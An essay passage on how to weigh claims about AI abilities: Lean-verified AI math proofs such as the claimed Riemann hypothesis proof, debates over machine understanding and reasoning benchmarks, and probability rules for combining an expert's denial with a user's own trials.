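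Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some were hard to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked ChatGPT, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This was a weak check, because a chatbot can be confidently wrong about a proof, and nobody can inspect its verdict step by step as they can a Lean proof.

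### Three proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single line.

In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Ross (2018), in *Has one of math’s greatest mysteries, the Riemann hypothesis, finally been solved?*, called his reputation stellar but said experts would need a full manuscript to check the proof. Other mathematicians never accepted it.

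Levent Alpöge was a less reassuring source. He worked for Anthropic and announced his proof on 20 November 2026, the day after the company's shares began trading. He admitted that he hadn't mastered much of the mathematics around it. He estimated that the full argument in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee reading 20 pages a day about 34 years. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper.

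The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and proof were correct. Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing one-line definition of the hypothesis, which he had not written. Dozens of people compiled his code. Sutherland found that the code relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a rebuild on an isolated computer produced an identical 61.6-gigabyte file.

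Several independent kernels accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of these kernels have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This is a useful check on the definition, because a subtly wrong one would probably not lead to the familiar equivalents.

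Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for twelve years without AI. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that it was too early to say whether Masullo's proof was correct, because there was no Lean version. Even with Vakil's support, Masullo still had to wait for others to read the proof, which is a slow process.

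Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Most people who believe Alpöge's proof have checked nothing, and few own a computer that could easily handle a file that size. But they are trusting other people about whether a program that many strangers ran on a public file reported an error, which is a much simpler matter than number theory. This is closer to Hardwig's trust in the attendant who checked his oil than to trust in a physicist.

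### What the Yang–Mills proof established

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI had left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced of it before releasing it, so at first nobody else could check it. The committee accepted the proof in November.

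OpenAI had described the result as part of a Millennium Prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called this extremely misleading in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, written after the committee released the Lean code. He quoted the official problem description, which excludes proofs of "weak existence" without further results. Roughly, such a proof shows that a series of approximations to the theory has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties a physical theory needs. Woit wrote that OpenAI had proved exactly this sort of existence.

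His objection is compatible with the committee's verdict, since a theorem can be true and still not be the one the prize requires. A layperson can look up the passage he quotes, but judging whether it applies to this proof takes knowledge of the subject, and rerunning the code won't help her do that.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, had also shown why the statement and the paper need to be checked separately. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code did contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Readers of the paper therefore can't assume that Lean has checked the proof in it.

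### Novelty, credit and importance

Even if the formal statement is exactly right, checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether someone has proved the result before. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026. The steps were valid, so Lean's kernel would not have flagged them, and finding the overlap required someone who knew the earlier work.

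Readers also can't tell much from a finished proof about how much of the work the model did. Alpöge's note lists 20 dated steps between 6 October and 16 November. He wrote that he had chosen the directions and analogies to explore, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. This is the best available account, but Alpöge was Claude's only collaborator and works for the company that makes Claude. Knuth's case is easier to judge because his note separates Claude's rule from his own proof of it.

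Outsiders have even less information about the 722 manuscripts. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had chosen some of the problems itself, because those problems were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can also choose research problems, which the proofs alone can't show. The Navier–Stokes solution led to a more serious dispute. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

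It also takes specialists to say which results matter. Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI's August results, however, shook the computer scientist Henry Yuen, who responded to them in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026). One of them was in an area he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student, and he wrote that he felt the importance of these problems in his bones. A layperson could run the code for both sets of results and still not know why the two experts reacted so differently.

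The importance of the Riemann hypothesis is not in similar doubt, but mathematicians also hope to learn something from a proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought Alpöge's proof was extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already posted a draft explanation of the proof's methods, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

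### The Leiden Declaration and Terence Tao

In June 2026, before most of these results, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* reported more than 130 signatories at publication, and by July the declaration's site listed 4,443. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

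The declaration is about how mathematicians should use AI, so signing it doesn't imply a belief that AI mathematics is mostly hype. According to the Lorentz Center, where the idea originated, the declaration accepts that AI can be a valuable tool, asks people to disclose their use of it, and holds mathematicians responsible for the correctness and originality of their work. IMA's press release, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, asks who gets the credit for an AI's proof and how anyone can tell whether the proof is new. Those were good questions to ask about the autumn's results, and a person can consider them urgent while believing that AI is very good at mathematics.

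Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, has revised his published assessments as the evidence has changed. In October 2025 he thought AI's most immediate use in mathematics was to speed up tedious work such as searching the literature, and he saw only isolated progress on hard problems. The Erdős episode fitted that description well. By May 2026 he had co-authored a paper with Barreto and Price on an Erdős problem that AI had helped to solve.

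His descriptions of current AI systems have held up better than his predictions of what would come next. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that when strangers tell Tao they have proved a conjecture, he asks them to check the proof in Lean first. An amateur can meet that demand as well as a professor can. Once the proof has passed, the author's reputation adds no evidence about whether it is valid.

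### Code, medicine and writing

Programs are the closest thing to proofs outside mathematics, and Lean began as a tool for checking software. De Moura says that proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so companies did it only in critical areas such as cryptography. Formal proof now takes much less work because of AI. AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task for which Buzzard had planned a five-year project. Months earlier, in April 2026, he had laughed when asked whether AI would help.

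Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, apply the same method to cryptographic software in commercial use. Tools translate the software into Lean, and AI systems then write proofs that it meets a mathematical specification. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI systems that wrote them.

However, the specification has to include everything that matters. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a test of a file-compression program with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The proof did not guarantee that the program was safe. A Claude agent tested the program with more than 105 million runs and found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the underlying software that Lean programs run on. It also found a way to make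 the program stop working, in a part that had no specification.

Most software comes with tests rather than a formal proof, so an experienced engineer's reading of the code still counts.

In medicine, a pharmacist can recalculate a dose that an AI system recommends, and a biopsy can sometimes confirm its diagnosis. But a patient who recovers after following its advice might have recovered anyway. Finding out whether the advice helps requires comparing many patients, which a layperson can't do. She has to rely on the people who ran the trial, but she can ask whether there was one and whether it tested the system her hospital plans to use.

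The parts of a piece of writing that are easiest to check are often not the most important. A lawyer can look up every case an AI-written brief cites and confirm that each exists and says what the brief claims. But she has to know the law to notice that the brief left out the case that would have won the argument.

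## Disputes about reasoning and understanding

A lawyer who has checked every citation in an AI-written brief may say that the system wrote a good brief. A colleague who has read it may agree, but reply that the system didn't understand the law. He is disputing how the system performs the task, not whether it does. Checking the brief directly tests whether the system can do the work, but it tests for understanding only given some assumption about how a system that understood the law would behave, and people's assumptions differ.

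In 2026 R&D World compared two readings of the same evidence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put progress towards artificial general intelligence at 70 to 80%, although he granted that current models still struggle with some basic tasks. Gary Marcus listed failures of that sort, such as a model that draws five hands when someone asks for three, and called language models "deeply flawed imitators". They disagree partly about whether these weaknesses will last. Brockman expects them to shrink within a couple of years, while Marcus thinks they come from how the models are built. They also disagree about whether imitating reasoning well enough amounts to reasoning.

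Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, note that scholars have nearly always had humans and other animals in mind when asking what understanding is. People who can explain a rule can usually follow it, so we seldom have to decide which ability "understanding" refers to, but language models can have one ability without the other.

### Bender's octopus

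The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published an influential argument against machine understanding in 2020. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, summarises the story at its centre. Two people on land send each other messages through the sea, and an intelligent octopus taps into the signals. It has never seen anything above the water, but it learns the patterns so well that it can send messages of its own, and the people believe they are reading another human's words. The octopus stands for a language model, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

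1. A language model learns only from form, meaning the written marks themselves.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nothing can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The story also explains why the octopus seems to understand. The people who receive its messages know what life on land is like, and they use that knowledge to give the signals meaning. The ELIZA effect shows how readily people do this.

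*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not others. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that Bender and Koller's definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with form. If so, no output, however good, could count against the conclusion. Someone who thinks much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words can reject premise 2 without disagreeing with Bender about what any machine will do.

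But Bender and Koller also predicted that more complicated questions would expose the octopus. Anyone can test this on a chatbot, and today's chatbots answer questions far more complicated than most people can think of. A defender could reply that premise 1 no longer describes these chatbots. As Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, companies also train their models on human workers' feedback, and some models accept images. The reply is fair, but it means the argument, even if sound, is about a kind of system few people now use.

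Other critics disputed premise 3. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation must already have some concept of communication, and that a language model could in principle come to understand language much as people do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers experimental evidence. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and vision models do the same for pictures. Researchers can map one set onto the other precisely enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. Text therefore carries a good deal of information about how the visible world is organised. Bender could answer that the researchers had the pictures, which the language model lacked.

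As with Chomsky and the stubborn sentence, Bender's training makes her a good authority on what linguists mean by "meaning", but an ordinary user's test of later models is better evidence of which questions they fail. The mapping experiments provide evidence about how much a system can learn from form. None of this evidence can show whether the definition of "meaning" is correct, because people can only choose whether to adopt it.

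### Clever Hans and tests made for people

Mitchell's own argument depends much less on a definition. When a student passes an exam, we assume that she hasn't memorised a vast collection of texts related to the questions and could answer similar questions worded differently. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, argues that neither assumption is yet safe for AI systems, so an exam score may not measure the same ability in an AI system as it does in a student.

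Mitchell gives evidence for both doubts. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4 did much better on those published before its training cutoff than on later ones, which suggests that the earlier ones were in its training data. When a business school professor reported that ChatGPT had earned an A+ on an exam question, Mitchell asked it about the same concept in different words and got an incoherent answer. This second test was a single trial that a user without her credentials could have run.

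Mitchell's favourite precedent is Clever Hans, a horse who lived in Germany in the early 20th century. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025, recounts his story. Hans answered arithmetic questions, read clocks and identified composers by tapping his hoof, even when his trainer was away. A German board studied him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine, and most biologists, psychologists and doctors were persuaded.

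The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or if the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was reading tiny changes in people's expressions that told him when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

Both expert opinion and direct assessment had failed. People who questioned Hans were especially unlikely to find the mistake, because they were unknowingly giving him the answers. A controlled experiment settled the matter by using questioners who didn't know the answers, since Hans could then answer correctly only if he worked them out himself.

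The comparison with AI is limited because a chatbot can pick up an answer from a leading prompt or its training text only if somebody already has that answer. Claude could not have picked up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, because nobody had one.

Mitchell's group has looked for subtler versions of the same problem. They gave AI models and people puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received each colour as an arbitrary number, and one of them based its rule on the sizes of those numbers, a mistake that marking the grids alone would not have revealed.

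Test scores can also understate a model's grasp of a problem. When the group gave the models pictures instead of numbers, the models solved far fewer puzzles, but they sometimes stated the correct rule and then failed for unrelated reasons, such as misjudging the size of the grid. Psychologists call this a difference between competence and performance.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published a study of models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder by degrees without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles:

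- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of counters swap places by sliding and jumping. With n counters of each colour this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
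- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

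Two further results seemed to show that the models weren't really reasoning. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it was well below its length limit. The models also failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

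*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) appeared as a reply within days. Alex Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's strongest point was that the models had received zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, since a boat that holds three can't carry six or more pairs across under the rules.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room, or stopped early to avoid a very long answer. Each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes), and the limit was 64,000, so a solution for 12 disks fits, at about 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 doesn't. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and corrected an error in an earlier version of the calculation.

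Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and had made their first mistake in the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle after about 40 of the 255 moves. They didn't accept the programs as evidence of reasoning, because standard solutions were probably in the training text.

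A small error rate per move can make a model's performance appear to collapse as puzzles get longer. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will solve the five-disk Hanoi puzzle (31 moves) on 73% of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle on 8% and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts, even though it works the same way on all three. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a later study of the same four puzzles, also attributes the limits to compounding errors, along with the number of moves available at each turn and how local their effects are. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because one model was nearly perfect at 31-move Hanoi puzzles yet went wrong by about the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

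The most useful evidence came from redesigned tests by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, only a few moves at a time. If long answers had been the problem, shorter ones should have solved it, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

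On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but the model can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. So Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles but largely wrong about output limits. Shojaee and colleagues had found a real weakness, though it was less general than they claimed.

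Apple's name probably helped the original paper get coverage in The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal, but some of the paper's puzzles were impossible to solve. This was the best objection in Lawsen's reply, which was written mainly by a chatbot, and anyone able to write a short search program could confirm it. A reader who gave a chatbot the eight-disk puzzle would have learned whether it succeeded, but not why, which was the point in dispute. Only the redesigned tests could distinguish between the explanations.

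By late 2026, AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs millions of lines long, so the weakness at eight disks had not stopped them from completing very long chains of exact steps. Those systems had a proof checker to catch their mistakes, while Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, comparing their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand although software could do it instantly. That is a sensible way to study what a model can do unaided, but someone who wants a job done will let the model use the software.

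### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses Grigory Potemkin's name for a model that can explain an idea but can't use it. According to legend, Potemkin put up fake villages to impress Catherine the Great. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't fit it, and then correctly answers that they don't rhyme.

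Their theory makes Mitchell's point about exams precise. An interpretation of a concept, f, is a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions, S, a keystone. A model has potemkin understanding if:

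f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

In other words, it passes a test that only people who understand the concept could pass, and still has the concept wrong.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write their own and edit others. The failure rates for these tasks cover only concepts that a model had defined correctly, and the researchers doubled the classification failure rate so that random guessing would score 1.

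A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, suspected that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger, and halved all of them. But the paper's caption mentions doubling only for classification, so the critic's other two figures are too low.

| Task | Published rate | Actual share wrong | Critic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% | 28% |
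| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 20% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 20% |

The critic's better objection is that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would also fail to write one, the definition isn't a keystone, and the models' failures aren't unique to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried stricter keystones that included some classification questions, which improved the results only modestly. Both points support their argument, but a claim about how people misunderstand things needs data from people. The critic also doubted that people would fail as often as the models did.

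A second test avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself. The researchers asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the example was good. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. Some of the incoherence was therefore specific to particular models rather than general to language models. On a related test, in which models wrote, answered and marked their own questions, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, and the critic couldn't explain why.

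Neither the authors' positions at MIT, Harvard and the University of Chicago nor the critic's lack of stated credentials made much difference to this dispute. Readers could check the complaint about doubling against the paper. They could also ask a current chatbot for a poem rhymed ABAB to see whether that failure persists, though this would not show how common such failures are. An experiment with people is still missing.

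A later study shows how hard it can be to infer a lack of understanding from errors. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that six models were much better at spotting mistakes in definitions than at recognising correct ones. The researchers attribute this to a shallow grasp of how terms are connected. But a model that understood the terms and was biased towards finding mistakes would also reject correct definitions. Telling the models that most of the definitions were correct might help distinguish the two explanations, since a warning about nonsense changed GPT-3's answers so much.

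### Telling a verbal dispute from a factual one

Two people have a verbal dispute if they agree about everything the system does and will do, and differ only over what to call it. The way to find out is to ask what each would expect to see on tasks that neither has tried:

1. Agree on the system, including its tools and settings.
2. Describe what it has done so far without using the words "reason" or "understand", until both sides accept the description.
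3. Have each side propose new tasks, and have both write down the probability that the system will succeed at each.
4. Where the probabilities differ, run the task. If they match on every task that either side can think of, treat what is left of the disagreement as verbal.

Suppose one person thinks a model solves river-crossing puzzles by recalling published solutions, and another thinks it works them out. They invent a rule that makes every published solution fail. The first person gives the model a 20% chance of solving the new version, and the second gives it 80%. If the model succeeds, an onlooker who thought both views equally likely should now give the second view an 80% chance of being right.

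The first person may then revise his view and say that the model can adapt a known solution but not find a new kind. That is legitimate if he also predicts which puzzle it will fail next, rather than only reinterpreting each success. Psychologists have argued this way since 2007 about whether babies prefer helpful characters, and Mitchell describes how each side designed experiments to test the other's explanation. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no clear preference.

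Bender's octopus argument mixes verbal and factual claims. The claim that form can't yield meaning is verbal if it is true by definition, while the claim that hard questions will expose the octopus is factual. Verbal disputes can still have consequences. Mitchell notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks. The comparison would be much less persuasive if people thought of a language model as a library.

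People who study mechanisms have a good answer to the claim that only results matter. Mitchell describes a neural network that distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions very accurately, but relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had more often measured the malignant ones. A clinic that photographed lesions in the same way could have been satisfied with the network for years. Someone who suspected that it wasn't really recognising cancer could have predicted that it would do worse once the rulers were gone.

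When someone says that an AI system lacks understanding, people who rely on it can also ask what errors to expect. If a lawyer is told that her AI system doesn't really understand contracts, she can ask which contracts it will get wrong. If the answer is "those with an unusual indemnity clause", she can test that claim the same afternoon. If the answer is that the system may get every contract right and still not understand them, she has learned how the speaker uses the word "understand", but has no new reason to doubt the system's work.

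## Standards for weighing an expert's word against one's own tests

Suppose the lawyer tries ten contracts with unusual indemnity clauses, and her AI system handles nine correctly. The computer scientist who warned her about such contracts hasn't seen her results and expects the system to get about half wrong. Philosophers have proposed rules for people who discover that they disagree. Most of these rules are for people who are equally well placed to judge, which these two may not be, but they are a good place to start.

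### Rules for disagreement

In the standard example, two friends separately split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person and the other $45. They have been equally good at such sums in the past, and neither is unusually tired or distracted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains that David Christensen, who devised the example, thinks each friend should now be about equally confident in the two answers. Philosophers call this view conciliatory because it requires people who disagree to move towards each other's opinions. In its simplest form, if one person gives a claim a 70% chance and her equal gives it 30%, both should move to 50%.

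Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also argues for giving an equal's conclusions the same weight as one's own. He calls an adviser whose judgement one trusts completely a guru, and his rule for gurus is different. Roughly, one should believe what one expects the guru would believe if she also had one's own extra evidence. So even if the lawyer treats the computer scientist as a guru, she can't just repeat his last statement. She has to ask what he would think if he had watched her test the ten contracts.

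It is seldom obvious whether two people are equals on a question. The encyclopedia lists things that make someone more likely to answer correctly, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias. A researcher usually knows more about how models fail, while a careful user may have more evidence about the model being judged and more skill at assessing its work. If neither can tell whose advantages are greater, the encyclopedia suggests they should probably respond as equals would.

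Conciliatory views usually include a requirement called Independence. To discount another person's opinion, one needs a reason that doesn't depend on the dispute itself. The lawyer can point out that the computer scientist has never used this version of the system, and he can point out that she chose the contracts herself. But she can't dismiss him as unreliable, and he can't dismiss her as gullible, just because they disagree. Both kinds of dismissal are common in arguments about AI.

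Kelly (2010) rejects the equal weight view because it leaves out what the original evidence supports. In one of his cases, the evidence justifies only 30% confidence in a hypothesis, but one person arrives at 70% and another at 90%. Under the equal weight view, they should split the difference and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that 80% has become reasonable just because they compared notes. On his total evidence view, they should weigh the original evidence as well as each other's opinions.

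Kelly also doubts Independence. Someone who knows the evidence for the Holocaust shouldn't have to set it aside before deciding how reliable a Holocaust denier is. Defenders of equal weight reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. A logician who has made a subtle error in a proof may reasonably believe the proof is correct if a capable colleague has approved it.

For a researcher and a user, the views differ in practice on whether a test result itself counts as evidence or counts only through the opinion of the person who ran the test. Kelly's view suits capability claims better because people can often repeat the test. If one of the two diners had a calculator, nobody would advise them to stay evenly divided between $43 and $45. But Independence is still a good rule for judging how much weight to give someone's opinion, especially when the system is no longer available to test.

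### Combining a denial with ten trials

A simplified calculation shows how much weight to give the expert's word and the lawyer's trials. Assume that the system handles either 90% or 50% of such contracts, and that the lawyer starts out thinking the two equally likely. Suppose the computer scientist has an 80% chance of denying the 90% figure if the true figure is 50%, and a 20% chance of denying it if the true figure is 90%. His denial is then four times as likely if the true figure is 50%, so it lowers her odds that the system handles 90% from even to 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%.

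Each success is 1.8 times as likely from the better system (0.9 / 0.5), and each failure is only a fifth as likely (0.1 / 0.5). Nine successes and one failure therefore multiply the odds by:

1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 39.7

Dividing the odds by 4 for the expert's denial leaves about 9.9 to 1, or 91%. The expert's word would have had to count about 40 to 1 against the system to cancel the evidence from the trials. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the trials. The lawyer would end at 52% if the system had handled only eight contracts, and at 11% if it had handled only seven.

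The lawyer's trials alone would put her at about 98%, and the computer scientist is at 20%, so averaging the two opinions gives 59%. That is too low, because his 20% takes no account of the trials. Elga's rule for a guru does give 91%, since that is what the computer scientist should believe once he accepts her results. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, discuss how hard it is to turn "equal weight" into an exact rule for probabilities.

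The 91% depends on the ten contracts being a random sample of the kind in question. Suppose the lawyer instead took them from a folder of well-known examples, on which the weaker system had a 35% chance of getting exactly nine right, rather than 1%. If the better system's chance of that score is still 39%, the trials multiply her odds by only 1.1, which puts her at 22%, about where the denial had left her. If she thinks there is even a 10% chance that the contracts were easy in this way, the 91% falls to 69%.

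The computer scientist's knowledge may therefore be most useful for judging whether the lawyer's tests were a fair sample, which the two of them weren't arguing about. His denial only lowered her probability from 98% to 91%. Showing her that the clauses she tested appear in every textbook, and so probably in the system's training text, would lower it to 22%. Users can count successes without help, but they often need a specialist to tell them whether their tasks were representative.

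Real systems can also have success rates other than 90% and 50%. A system that handles 90% of contracts is only about twice as likely to succeed in nine of ten trials as one that handles 75%. Ten trials can therefore be good evidence against the computer scientist's estimate without showing that the system is reliable enough to use.

### What a claimant owes

The same arithmetic shows why someone who says an AI system can do a task should explain how she found out. The table shows what the lawyer should conclude if she reported "nine out of ten" but left something out.

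| What she left out | Probability that the system is the better one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% |
| An eleventh contract, which the system got wrong | 66% |
| The contracts were ones a weaker system would also handle | 22% |
| She allowed three tries per contract and counted any success | Less than 1% |

The last row is so low because extra tries help the weaker system a lot. If its tries are independent, it will get 87.5% of contracts right at least once in three tries, so nine out of ten is a typical score. The better system would nearly always get all ten, so a score of nine is strong evidence that the system is the weaker one.

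A claimant therefore owes her audience at least:

- the exact version of the model, the date, and any tools or settings she used;
- her prompts, and how she chose the tasks;
- how many attempts she made and who judged them;
- any help a person gave along the way;
- the failures.

The version and date also let other people repeat the test, and tell later readers when it may have gone out of date.

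Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* is a good example of such a report. The writer tried AI on several tasks from their job and explained that more effort could have improved the results. In one task, the coding agent Claude Code had to copy an interactive web page for a complex economic model. Its version worked but had too many factual errors for the writer to use. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on its first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. A reader can disagree with those forecasts and still learn from the trial.

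Human help is harder to describe, because people who work with a model for weeks may not remember who thought of what. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes an announcement in which Alpöge tried to describe his own. Alpöge wrote that he had chosen to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and had found the right place to apply them. He credited Claude with a later step, choosing the length of a chain of constructions used in the argument. This detail lets other mathematicians judge how much ingenuity Claude's step took, which they couldn't do if he had only called Claude a great help.

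### What a denier owes

An expert's denial that a system can do a task is evidence only if the expert would be less likely to make it when the system can do the task. If the computer scientist would have denied that the system works no matter what the system did, his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the lawyer can go back to 98%. He should therefore tell her what result would change his mind, and he should already have looked for that result on a current system.

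Marcus did much of this in *Image generation*, where he named the model (Google's Imagen 4), the request (a horse riding an astronaut) and the score (no successes in four attempts). Readers could work out that four failures rule out only success rates above about 53%, and could try the same request on later systems. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. The image doesn't contradict what Marcus reported about Imagen 4, but anyone who still used his example to show what AI can't draw would be wrong.

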